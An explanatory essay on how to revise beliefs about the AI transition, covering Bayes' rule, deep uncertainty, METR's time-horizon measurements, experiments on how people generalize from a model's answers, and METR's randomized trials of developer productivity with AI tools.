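# Updating beliefs about the AI transition: firsthand use, new evidence, and when to change one's mind

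## Revising beliefs when nobody knows how AI will turn out

The AI transition is the shift from a world where people do nearly all skilled mental work to one where artificial intelligence (AI) does a large share of it. It is under way, but nobody knows how fast it will go or how it will end. A government deciding whether to license data centers or a student choosing a degree still has to act on some belief about what AI will do in five or ten years. New evidence about such beliefs arrives almost weekly, as companies release models and other people use and test them. Updating, or belief revision, means changing a view by as much as new evidence warrants. Probability theory gives an exact rule for doing this, but most of the inputs it requires are in dispute when the subject is AI.

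### What is uncertain, and how deeply

Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress. In *International AI safety report 2026*, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises an international scientific assessment in which progress between now and 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, a range that excludes very little. According to Computer Weekly's account of the assessment, developers' huge investments suggest that they expect further gains, but shortages of energy, good training data or chips could hold progress back.

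Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive vary even more. AGI is roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, compares the main forecasting methods. Language models wrote most of the draft, which Sarma and colleagues then checked and revised. The central estimates from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate computing power fell in the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain only part of this variation.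 People with similar training, in the same organization, still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

Forecasters disagree more about AI's effects than about its timing. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects published views. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks economic growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade. Goldman Sachs estimated a total gain of 7% in world output over ten years, and the economist Daron Acemoglu expects a modest boost. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI far more capable than humans would probably lead to human extinction. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, growth stays at an unremarkable 5% a year until then. Even a perfect forecast of what models can do would leave much of this disagreement unresolved, because a capability's effects also depend on where people deploy it and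 how others respond.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) supply the standard term, "deep uncertainty", for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the forces at work, the probabilities to use in it, or how to value the possible outcomes. They add that factors hard to imagine today may come to dominate the long-term future, so any list of outcomes may be incomplete. The AI transition has all of these features. An economist who treats AI as one more productivity tool and a researcher who expects AI to speed up its own development have different models of the transition. A security official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still weigh the dangers against the gains differently.

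When uncertainty is this deep, Lempert (2025) warns in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, advice built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. As an alternative, Lempert and colleagues proposed in 2003 looking for policies that do reasonably well across hundreds or even millions of simulated futures, and adapting them as information comes in. This approach helps people choose actions, but they still need beliefs, because adapting to new information requires judging how much it means. In this setting, a probability becomes one person's degree of confidence, and another sensible person may hold a different one.

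### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule connects a person's prior, the probability she gives a claim before she sees a piece of evidence, with her posterior, the probability she gives it afterwards. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1:4, one chance for the claim against four chances against it. Updating then takes one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

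The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the claim that AI will carry out most AI research by the end of 2028. Then a test result appears that had a 60% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. A colleague who began at 50% and accepts the same ratio goes from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Both people's odds have tripled, but they still disagree about how likely the claim is.

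Before a person sees a result, the belief she expects to hold afterward must, on average, equal her present belief. If she now thinks a claim is 20% likely, for example, she might expect a 28% chance of rising to 43% and a 72% chance of falling to about 11%, which average out to 20%. This limits how often she can expect a large change of mind.

The strength of evidence depends on how much more probable it is on one view than on another, not on how striking it looks. In experiments, people misjudge both strong and weak evidence. A year of steady economic growth, for example, is about as probable on Acemoglu's view as on Yudkowsky's, so it gives little reason to switch between them. If growth were still steady by 2030, though, that would count heavily against Aschenbrenner's 30% growth.

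### Firsthand use, measurement and testimony

The main difficulty is judging the likelihood ratio, which depends on how the evidence came about. Firsthand use means working with an AI system oneself on tasks one can judge. A lawyer who gives a model a contract she knows by heart learns something about the model that she couldn't learn from published scores. But she has tried only a few tasks, which she chose herself, and she never sees how the same work would have gone without the model.

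Measurement uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule instead of a handful of examples. Much of the measurement in the debate comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023. Most of its funding comes from private philanthropy, and it accepts free computing credits but no money from the AI companies.

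METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR makes its best-known product, a chart of time horizons. The chart is based on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software. Staff hire skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and record how long they take. They then run each AI model six times on every task and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human working time. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person. The person in the comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor.

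By this measure, progress has been steep. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists task lengths of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added longer tasks to the set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

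Such numbers are noisy. The confidence interval around those 12 hours ran from 5 to 66, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. They also suffer from a selection effect, meaning that the tasks measured are not typical of all tasks. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, which is true of few jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the real-world horizon at 80% success at about nine minutes in Google and 16 in OpenAI. Estimates from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam's OpenAI figure rests on an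 adjustment, so the exact multiple is less reliable than the finding that real-world horizons are shorter, which OpenAI itself concedes.

Most of what anyone knows about AI is testimony, meaning reports from experts, companies, journalists and friends. The listener usually cannot check it, and the speaker often has a stake in the matter. A good track record is a reason to give testimony more weight. Several studies have asked superforecasters about AI, who are generalists who proved accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. But their record comes mostly from other subjects, and Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting has no set of resolved questions for checking anyone's accuracy.

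In an investigation from autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that this measurement may overstate the gain because it relies on easily checked tasks. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up from the latest model at as much as 12 times. These impressions came from daily firsthand use, but METR treated them as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's speed is not the same as a company's rate of progress. Anthropic then used its right to redact the public version and removed most of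 the evidence METR had found most useful, so people outside the two organizations largely have to take METR's word for the estimate.

### Where the rule fails in practice

Bayes' rule divides probability among the hypotheses on a list. A possibility left off the list has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. For example, someone in 2025 might have given a 50% chance to AI progress stalling and 50% to AI soon matching people at all office work. In November 2026 she learns that models finish week-long software tasks. She also learns that METR asked models to design tests of AI for its own research, and its staff judged none of the tests good enough to use. If she would have given this combination of results a 1% chance under the first hypothesis and 4% under the second, the rule raises the second to 80%, even though the results were unlikely under both. She lacked a third hypothesis,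 in which AI advances quickly where a computer can check the answer and lags where the work calls for judgment.

Evidence that looks improbable under every hypothesis being considered is a sign that the list of hypotheses needs revising before their probabilities do. Lempert and colleagues hold that any small number of stories about the future is bound to be wrong, so they use computers to generate many. A person working alone can at least reserve some probability for "something else". This only partly solves the problem, because nobody can say how probable a piece of evidence would be under a hypothesis that doesn't specify what would happen.

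The opposite mistake is to overcount evidence. Two likelihood ratios can be multiplied in full only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both assuming the claim is true and assuming it is false. Ten independent results, each with a ratio of 3, would take the person in the earlier example from 20% to above 99.99%, but ten reports of one such result should take her only to 43%. METR's study of Anthropic reached the public through Infobae, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Rodriguez's podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up the making of better AI). Someone who follows all three has heard about only one investigation. Sometimes two outlets even run the same article, as The Indian Express and The Star did with the one The Star titled *How do you measure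 an AI boom?* (2026).

Some overlaps between sources are harder to spot. Sarma and colleagues are encouraged that surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models have all shifted toward earlier dates. But the people behind these methods watch the same model releases and read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. How much a report adds also depends on what its reader had already taken into account. Zvi made only minor updates on METR's study because he had already made major ones based on what the companies were saying. Someone who had discounted those statements as self-interested had more to learn from an outside check. Zvi adds that a major update now indicates an earlier mistake. That is too strict as a general rule, because someone with a well-founded estimate of 20% will sometimes see strong evidence that justifies a major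 update.

### Overreaction, underreaction and motivated reasoning

Overreaction is moving a belief further than the evidence warrants. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about current AI, accuses social-media commentators of overreacting in their alarm at one new point on METR's chart. Underreaction is moving a belief less than the evidence warrants. Cotra (2026) describes her own underreaction in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she forecast a top time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, one model had already reached an estimated 12 hours, and she found her forecast much too conservative. Motivated reasoning is letting the conclusion one wants to reach affect how one weighs evidence. For example, The Star describes enthusiasts taking METR's chart as proof that AGI is close and worriers taking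 it as proof of coming catastrophe, though the chart measures neither.

None of these is easy to establish from outside. A wrong forecast does not show that the forecaster weighed the evidence badly, because things with a 20% chance do happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, and Cotra concedes in her title that this was a repeat. Disagreement after the same news does not reveal a motive either, since the two colleagues with different priors ended at 43% and 75% by correct arithmetic. A better check is to ask, before a result comes out, which result would count against one's view.

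Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments do something similar and decide in advance which observations will force a reassessment. One of their examples is an AI system that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, which would require revising the assumptions behind longer timelines. METR's measure was about one working week in November 2026 and doubling every few months, so this could happen during 2027. People may well disagree about whether it has happened unless they decide beforehand whether METR's self-contained tasks count as projects, or only the messier work that companies give their own agents.

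## Judging a model from a handful of its answers

Many people base their view of what AI can do on a few answers they have seen themselves. A lawyer trying a new model might ask it to find the termination clause in a contract she knows well. If the answer is right, she has to decide which other tasks it is evidence about. It is probably evidence about how the model handles other contracts, and perhaps legal drafting, but not tax arithmetic. After several trials she has a rough idea of where the model is reliable, and she gives it the tasks she expects it to do well.

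Someone testing a model can easily check its answers if she sticks to work she can judge. She is more likely to go wrong by assuming that tasks that look similar to her are also similar for the model, or by taking a short run of right answers as proof that wrong ones are rare.

### From one answer to other questions

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for how people use a model's answer to one question to judge how it would do on another. They measured it with a survey in which each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests, on subjects from law to logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 judgments.

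In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, people usually kept their first estimate. This is often the right response. Models that are good at arithmetic and models that are bad at it are about equally likely to answer a question about a television sitcom correctly, so the likelihood ratio for a correct answer is close to 1. To learn more about the answers that do change minds, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick out pairs likely to produce a change, and they used mostly those in the main survey. BERT's estimates put the chance of changing someone's belief about another question at 46% for a wrong answer and 32% for a right one. For example, someone who sees a model get a color wrong will probably trust its chemistry less, while someone who sees it name the color correctly learns little about its chemistry.

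These habits can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the weaker model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get no errors. The same user may conclude that the stronger model can do all mathematics and give it everything. If the user has ten problems of each kind, the weaker model gets 10 right, and the stronger one gets 20 right and 10 wrong. The user is better off with the stronger model only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good, which could be true when brainstorming but is very unlikely when calculating drug doses.

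Vafa and colleagues then looked for this effect in eight real models. Users should be surer of a model before handing over a task where a mistake would do more harm. For a user who needs to be only 50% sure, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569 out of 1 for how well its results matched people's expectations. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, it scored worst, at 0.379, behind the much smaller Alpaca at 0.392. That reversal is weak evidence because the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is tiny, the result rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the expectations are BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The survey also did not name the models, so participants could not use anything they already knew about GPT-4.

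The individual failures are more convincing. After seeing Llama-2, an open model from Meta, correctly calculate an economic quantity, participants became more confident that it could solve a plain arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong. It also correctly tracked soccer players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed a nearly identical one.

### Assuming that what is hard for people is hard for AI

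People lower their opinion of someone's mathematical ability when she gets an easy sum wrong and raise it when she solves a hard problem. Both inferences are reasonable, because people who can solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people reason about AI in the same way, even where its successes follow a different pattern. They call this human projection.

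Their first experiment used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and it did no better on the easy problems than on the hard ones. The 911 participants who estimated its chances of answering correctly gave it about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. The participants' average estimate of 80% was close to the model's actual score, but they were wrong to expect more errors on the harder problems.

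Dreyfuss and Raux then showed participants one of ChatGPT's results and asked them to reconsider their estimate for another problem. Their regression implies that a success on a problem most people miss raised estimates by about 13 percentage points more than a success on a problem nearly everyone gets right. A failure on an easy problem lowered estimates by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. How hard a problem was for people had no bearing on this model's performance, so participants were wrong to give more weight to successes on hard problems and failures on easy ones.

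Longer experience corrected this only partly. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, only 55% of participants had settled on the best policy after 60 trials, and 34% gave the AI every problem. When the same AI was presented as a "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% gave it every problem.

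These groups had fewer than 60 people each. In an earlier sample of 309, the black-box presentation also reduced overuse but did not make the best policy more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which set was easier for people, so they labeled the sets "grade school" and "high school" in the later, smaller sample.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) also found that people are slow to learn what a model is good at. They had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how another person or an AI had scored on each set. Most workers then saw the true score. Their estimates settled after four to six sets but were still inaccurate. Even at the end, they estimated that a high-scoring AI got about 0.6 more questions right per set than an equally good person. They also expected an AI's scores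 in art history, video games, cities and mathematics to rise and fall together more than a person's would. When a weak AI did worse overall than they expected, they lowered their estimates for all four subjects, including two where they had been underestimating it.

This seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers don't change people's beliefs about other questions. The amount of evidence probably explains the difference. A single answer about a painting is weak evidence of mathematical ability, but a score on a dozen questions looks like a measure of general ability, and people seem more willing to attribute a single general ability to an AI than to a person.

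Dreyfuss and Raux tested projection outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of human-checked answers, so its usual mistake is to give good advice on the wrong topic. The 905 participants, all parents or expecting a child, saw five real exchanges, three with useful answers and two with useless ones. Half of the participants saw useless answers that were understandable misreadings, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. The other half saw stranger misreadings, such as advice on baby food brands in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated both kinds equally useless.

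The stranger mistakes lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did. When participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a list of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it, which is only about 6 and 15 people. Most of Dewey's answers were good, so those who rejected it probably missed useful advice. Even so, Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational. People who know nothing about how a system works need some starting point for judging it, and human performance is a familiar one.

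### Whether this still holds

These experiments used older models, including ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2, and nobody appears to have repeated them with 2026 models. The closest later work suggests that people still misjudge AI on easy tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54% used it when they had the chance. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that people expected AI to save time on both easy and difficult tasks, but it saved time only on the difficult ones.

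Newer models fail at far fewer of the problems in these experiments, but their abilities are still uneven. OpenAI's agents, for example, did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models to users. How hard a task is for people is still some guide to how hard it is for a model. METR's time horizons depend on models succeeding less often at software tasks that take people longer. Someone who expects a model to fail more often at a two-day programming task than at a ten-minute one is projecting, and she is probably right. Projection is riskier when she compares different kinds of work, or assumes a model that can do something impressive can also do simpler related tasks.

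### Failures too rare to see

A user who groups tasks correctly still needs to try enough of them. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of contract question wrong 2% of the time. The chance that it gets 20 in a row right is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67%. If 1,000 lawyers each try 20 questions, about 670 of them will see no failures, and the other 330 will see at least one, a failure rate of 5% or more. None of them will observe the true rate of 2%, and they could disagree in good faith about whether the model is reliable, all citing firsthand use.

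The chance of seeing no failure at all falls slowly when failures are rare:

| True failure rate | 20 tries | 50 tries | 150 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 67% | 36% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 78% | 47% |

Twenty right answers are strong evidence against a bad model, since they are about 58 times as likely from a model that fails 2% of the time as from one that fails 20% of the time. They barely help to tell a good model from an excellent one, because they are only about 1.5 times as likely from a model that fails 0.1% of the time as from one that fails 2% of the time. These ratios also hold only if failures occur at random. If the model fails only on contracts with later amendments, a lawyer who tests it on contracts without amendments won't see a failure, however many she tries.

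People also act differently on a rare risk depending on how they learn about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the odds, and the other half had to discover them by clicking two buttons as often as they liked before choosing one to play for money. In one problem, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking.

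Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. People who read about a rare event tend to act as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn about it from experience act as if it were less likely. Small samples explain much of the gap. The students typically clicked only 15 times per problem, and 78% of them met the rare event less often than its true odds implied.

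Researchers disagree about whether anything besides sampling error causes the gap. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, examine Fox and Hadar's argument that the gap comes from sampling error, because people who draw only a few times often miss the rare event by chance. Either way, 20 tries can mislead the lawyer even if she reasons perfectly about what she saw. If choices about AI resemble choices between gambles, a published failure rate of 2% might put her off a model she would trust too much after a week of using it.

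It also matters whether she learns about the model before she relies on it or while she does. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* distinguishes experiments in which people sample freely before they choose from experiments in which every draw counts toward their payoff. Testing a model on old contracts is like free sampling. If she learns on live work instead and gives up after one early failure, she will never get the evidence that could have shown her she was unlucky.

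### What working with a model does to beliefs

Two 2026 studies asked people about AI before and after they used it for their own kind of work. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had teams of students write short research proposals, some with AI and some without. On a five-point scale, the students assigned to work with AI rated its helpfulness at 3.25 before and 3.57 after, and their trust in its recommendations rose from 2.73 to 2.93. They reported a smaller speed-up (3.21) than they had expected (3.53) and became slightly less confident about fitting AI into their research, but they needed less effort than expected to fix its output.

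The students' ratings rose on some questions and fell on others, which a single question about whether they liked AI would have hidden. But only 19 students worked with AI, some answered just one of the two questionnaires, and shifts of a third of a point in a group that small could be chance. Chen and colleagues call the result descriptive and do not claim that using AI caused the changes. Human reviewers gave the same average score to proposals written with AI and those written without it, so the students' higher opinion of AI's helpfulness does not show that AI improved their work.

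*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) followed 22 software developers at the German company SAP for four days. Afterward, 12 said that the study had affected their view of generative AI, 9 said it had not, and one was neutral. The 12 had about as much work experience as the others, but they had used AI less before the study and rated themselves less skilled with it. One of the 12 had not previously had the coding assistant GitHub Copilot installed and now used it often. Several of the unaffected developers said they already knew what the tools could and couldn't do.

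This is roughly how people should update. A beginner can learn a great deal from a few days of use, while someone with two years of experience learns little more. But the figure of 12 does not show that the beginners' new views were more accurate. The developers were reporting their own change of mind to the researchers who had asked them to use the tools. During the study, their productivity ratings were also not statistically significantly higher for development tasks done with AI than for those done without it.

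Firsthand use may also make people less open to what others tell them about AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched a video presenting language models as companions credited the models with more mental capacities. The video had less effect on people who had also used a model's answers to complete factual tasks.

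In large surveys, people who use AI are more optimistic about it, but this does not show that use makes people optimistic. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, analyzed answers that 4,538 Americans gave to the Pew Research Center in August 2024. Among people of the same age, education, income and political leaning, the odds of giving a more positive answer about AI's effect on the country over the next 20 years were about 1.7 times as high for users of generative AI as for non-users. As Rafe and Das point out, people who already expected good things from AI may have been more likely to try it, and others may have tried it, disliked it and stopped. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations. Researchers could do so by giving randomly chosen non-users access to a model and comparing their views with those of the remaining non-users some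 months later.

### A better personal test set

The lawyer could learn much more from a test she prepares in advance. She would start with the kinds of work she is thinking of handing over and draw examples of each at random from the past year's files, because she would probably choose the interesting ones if she picked them herself. She should keep the routine items that no junior colleague would get wrong, since projection would lead her to skip them. She should also include some near-copies, such as the same clause with a different date, because a model can get one version right and the other wrong.

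Before running the test, she would write down the right answer to each question and how likely she thinks the model is to get it. She could then compare her estimates with the results for each kind of work to see where she had misjudged the model. The written estimates would also keep her from persuading herself later that she had expected a failure all along. A colleague could mix the model's answers with people's answers and remove the labels, so she grades them all by the same standard. Like METR, she could also repeat at least some questions, because a model may answer the same question differently the next time.

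How many questions a user needs to test a model on before relying on it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, she should use the model only where she expects it to be right at least 90% of the time. A model that is right exactly 90% of the time has less than a 5% chance of answering 29 questions in a row correctly, so doing that is decent evidence that a model is right more than 90% of the time. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, she needs a success rate of 99%, and the same standard of evidence takes 299 right answers in a row. Few people will write a test that long, so for work where a rare mistake would be very harmful, she is better off checking every answer or looking for a published test with many more questions of the same kind.

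She can run the same test on each new model, as long as she keeps the questions off the internet, where they could end up in a model's training data. If she adds questions that the old model got wrong in daily use, she should score those separately. The old model may have missed some of them by bad luck, so even a new model that is no better overall will probably get some of them right and look like an improvement.

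## Developers who felt faster than the clock showed

A lawyer who has tested a model on her own files knows roughly how often it is right, but she doesn't know whether it saves her time. She can't find out directly by doing the same task with and without the model, because remembering the first attempt would affect the second. Researchers get around this by randomly assigning many tasks to be done with or without AI and comparing the average times. METR has run two such trials with software developers. In the first, AI slowed the developers down, but they believed afterward that it had sped them up.

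### The first trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

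The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They forecast beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take 143 minutes with it, but the developers would think it had taken 96. Outside experts who knew how the trial would work were even further off. On average, 34 economics experts predicted a saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

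The developers logged their own times, so they could report how long a task had taken. They could also tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. They went wrong only when they compared a task's actual time with how long it would have taken without AI, which nobody observes.

The evidence that these developers misjudged their speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero, so AI may have barely slowed them. But even a 2% slowdown is 22 percentage points away from the 20% time saving they believed they had.

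### Why the developers did not notice

Becker and colleagues analyzed 84 hours of screen recordings to see where the time went. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

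Developers may have judged their speed partly by how hard they had worked. Some said that using AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the trial. Their expectations probably mattered too. Seeing an assistant write a working function in seconds makes a strong impression, but it is weak evidence of a saving because it happens whether or not the assistant saves time overall. The time lost to waiting and making corrections comes in small pieces that are easy to forget. These explanations are conjecture. Nate Rush, who helped run the trial, said in an interview for Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain the gap between how fast developers thought they were and how fast they were measured to be.

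Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was overoptimism, which could lead developers to use AI where it didn't help. The others were the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size and age of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. A typical project was ten years old and had over a million lines of code. Someone starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code could have gained a lot from the same tools.

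With only 16 developers, the trial could not show how much the effect varied from person to person. Becker and colleagues also suspected that developers who relied heavily on AI had been less willing to join. This reluctance became the main problem in the next trial.

### A trial that developers did not want to join

METR began its second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed over 800 tasks. By then, more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a whole task instead of suggesting pieces of code. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the returning developers' time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR warned that neither estimate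 reliably measured AI's effect on these developers.

More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

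Randomization cannot correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would cut the time for seven of them by 5% and for the other three by 75%, reducing the total from 20 hours to 14.8, a saving of 26%. If she keeps those three out of the trial because she would hate to do them by hand, even a perfect experiment on the other seven will find a saving of only 5%.

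The tasks developers did submit suggest the bias was real. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers' expectations also roughly predicted the speedup on the tasks they didn't submit, including those tasks would have raised the average. For this reason, METR considers its own estimates a likely lower bound. It also had trouble timing developers who worked on something else while an agent ran.

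The refusals are some evidence that AI saves developers time, since few people would turn down paid work to keep using a tool that barely helped them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, treats them as a reason to believe the gains are large. But people may also refuse because working with AI is more pleasant, and the developers in the first trial liked a tool that had slowed them down. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which would have put off some developers whatever they thought of AI. Refusals are still more likely if AI saves a lot of time than if it saves little, so they should raise one's estimate of the gain, but by less than if speed were the only reason to refuse.

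METR's latest trial avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI and giving them all the same task, so participants couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. However, the pilot covers a single task and has no group without AI, so it measures the gain from moving to a better model, not the gain from AI as a whole.

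### A result that outlived its tools

The first trial produced a striking result that skeptics could cite. PJ Hagerty, who leads AI advocacy at IBM, told Davison that the hype about coding assistants may exceed their usefulness. Hagerty's colleague Chris Hay thought the result relevant but warned against concluding that AI is useless.

Journalists kept quoting the 19% slowdown after METR had changed its view. In June 2026, four months after METR's update, IT Brew cited the figure without mentioning the update. On July 24, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) ran the result as news under a headline that means "AI coding lowers developers' efficiency by 19%", though the data were more than a year old. The blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) says the original result had been "all over the place", but its author came across METR's February update only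 months later. The author then read the new figures as a sign of a fairly large gain, although METR had called them very weak evidence of the gain's size.

In July 2025, the trial gave skeptics a good argument against the claim that AI sped up all programming, and a better one against treating developers' feeling of being faster as proof. It was much weaker evidence about the future, because a slowdown with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about equally probable whether or not later models turn out to help a great deal. Becker and colleagues had warned that better models might soon speed up even these developers. Someone who still cited the slowdown in mid-2026 as a fact about current tools was underreacting to a year of new evidence, including METR's own.

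Part of a finding about AI can go out of date while the rest holds up. The slowdown depended on tools that changed within months, but the misjudgment came from how people perceive their own work, which probably changes more slowly. Kwa, however, attributes part of the misjudgment to the developers' inexperience with AI. Because the publication date can mislead, readers of an old result should check when the researchers collected the data and which models people used, and then ask which parts of the finding a better model would change.

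### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, a factor called uplift. But when METR asked how much AI had increased the value of their work, the median was only 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording. The difference matters to forecasters who use uplift to estimate how soon AI will speed up its own development.

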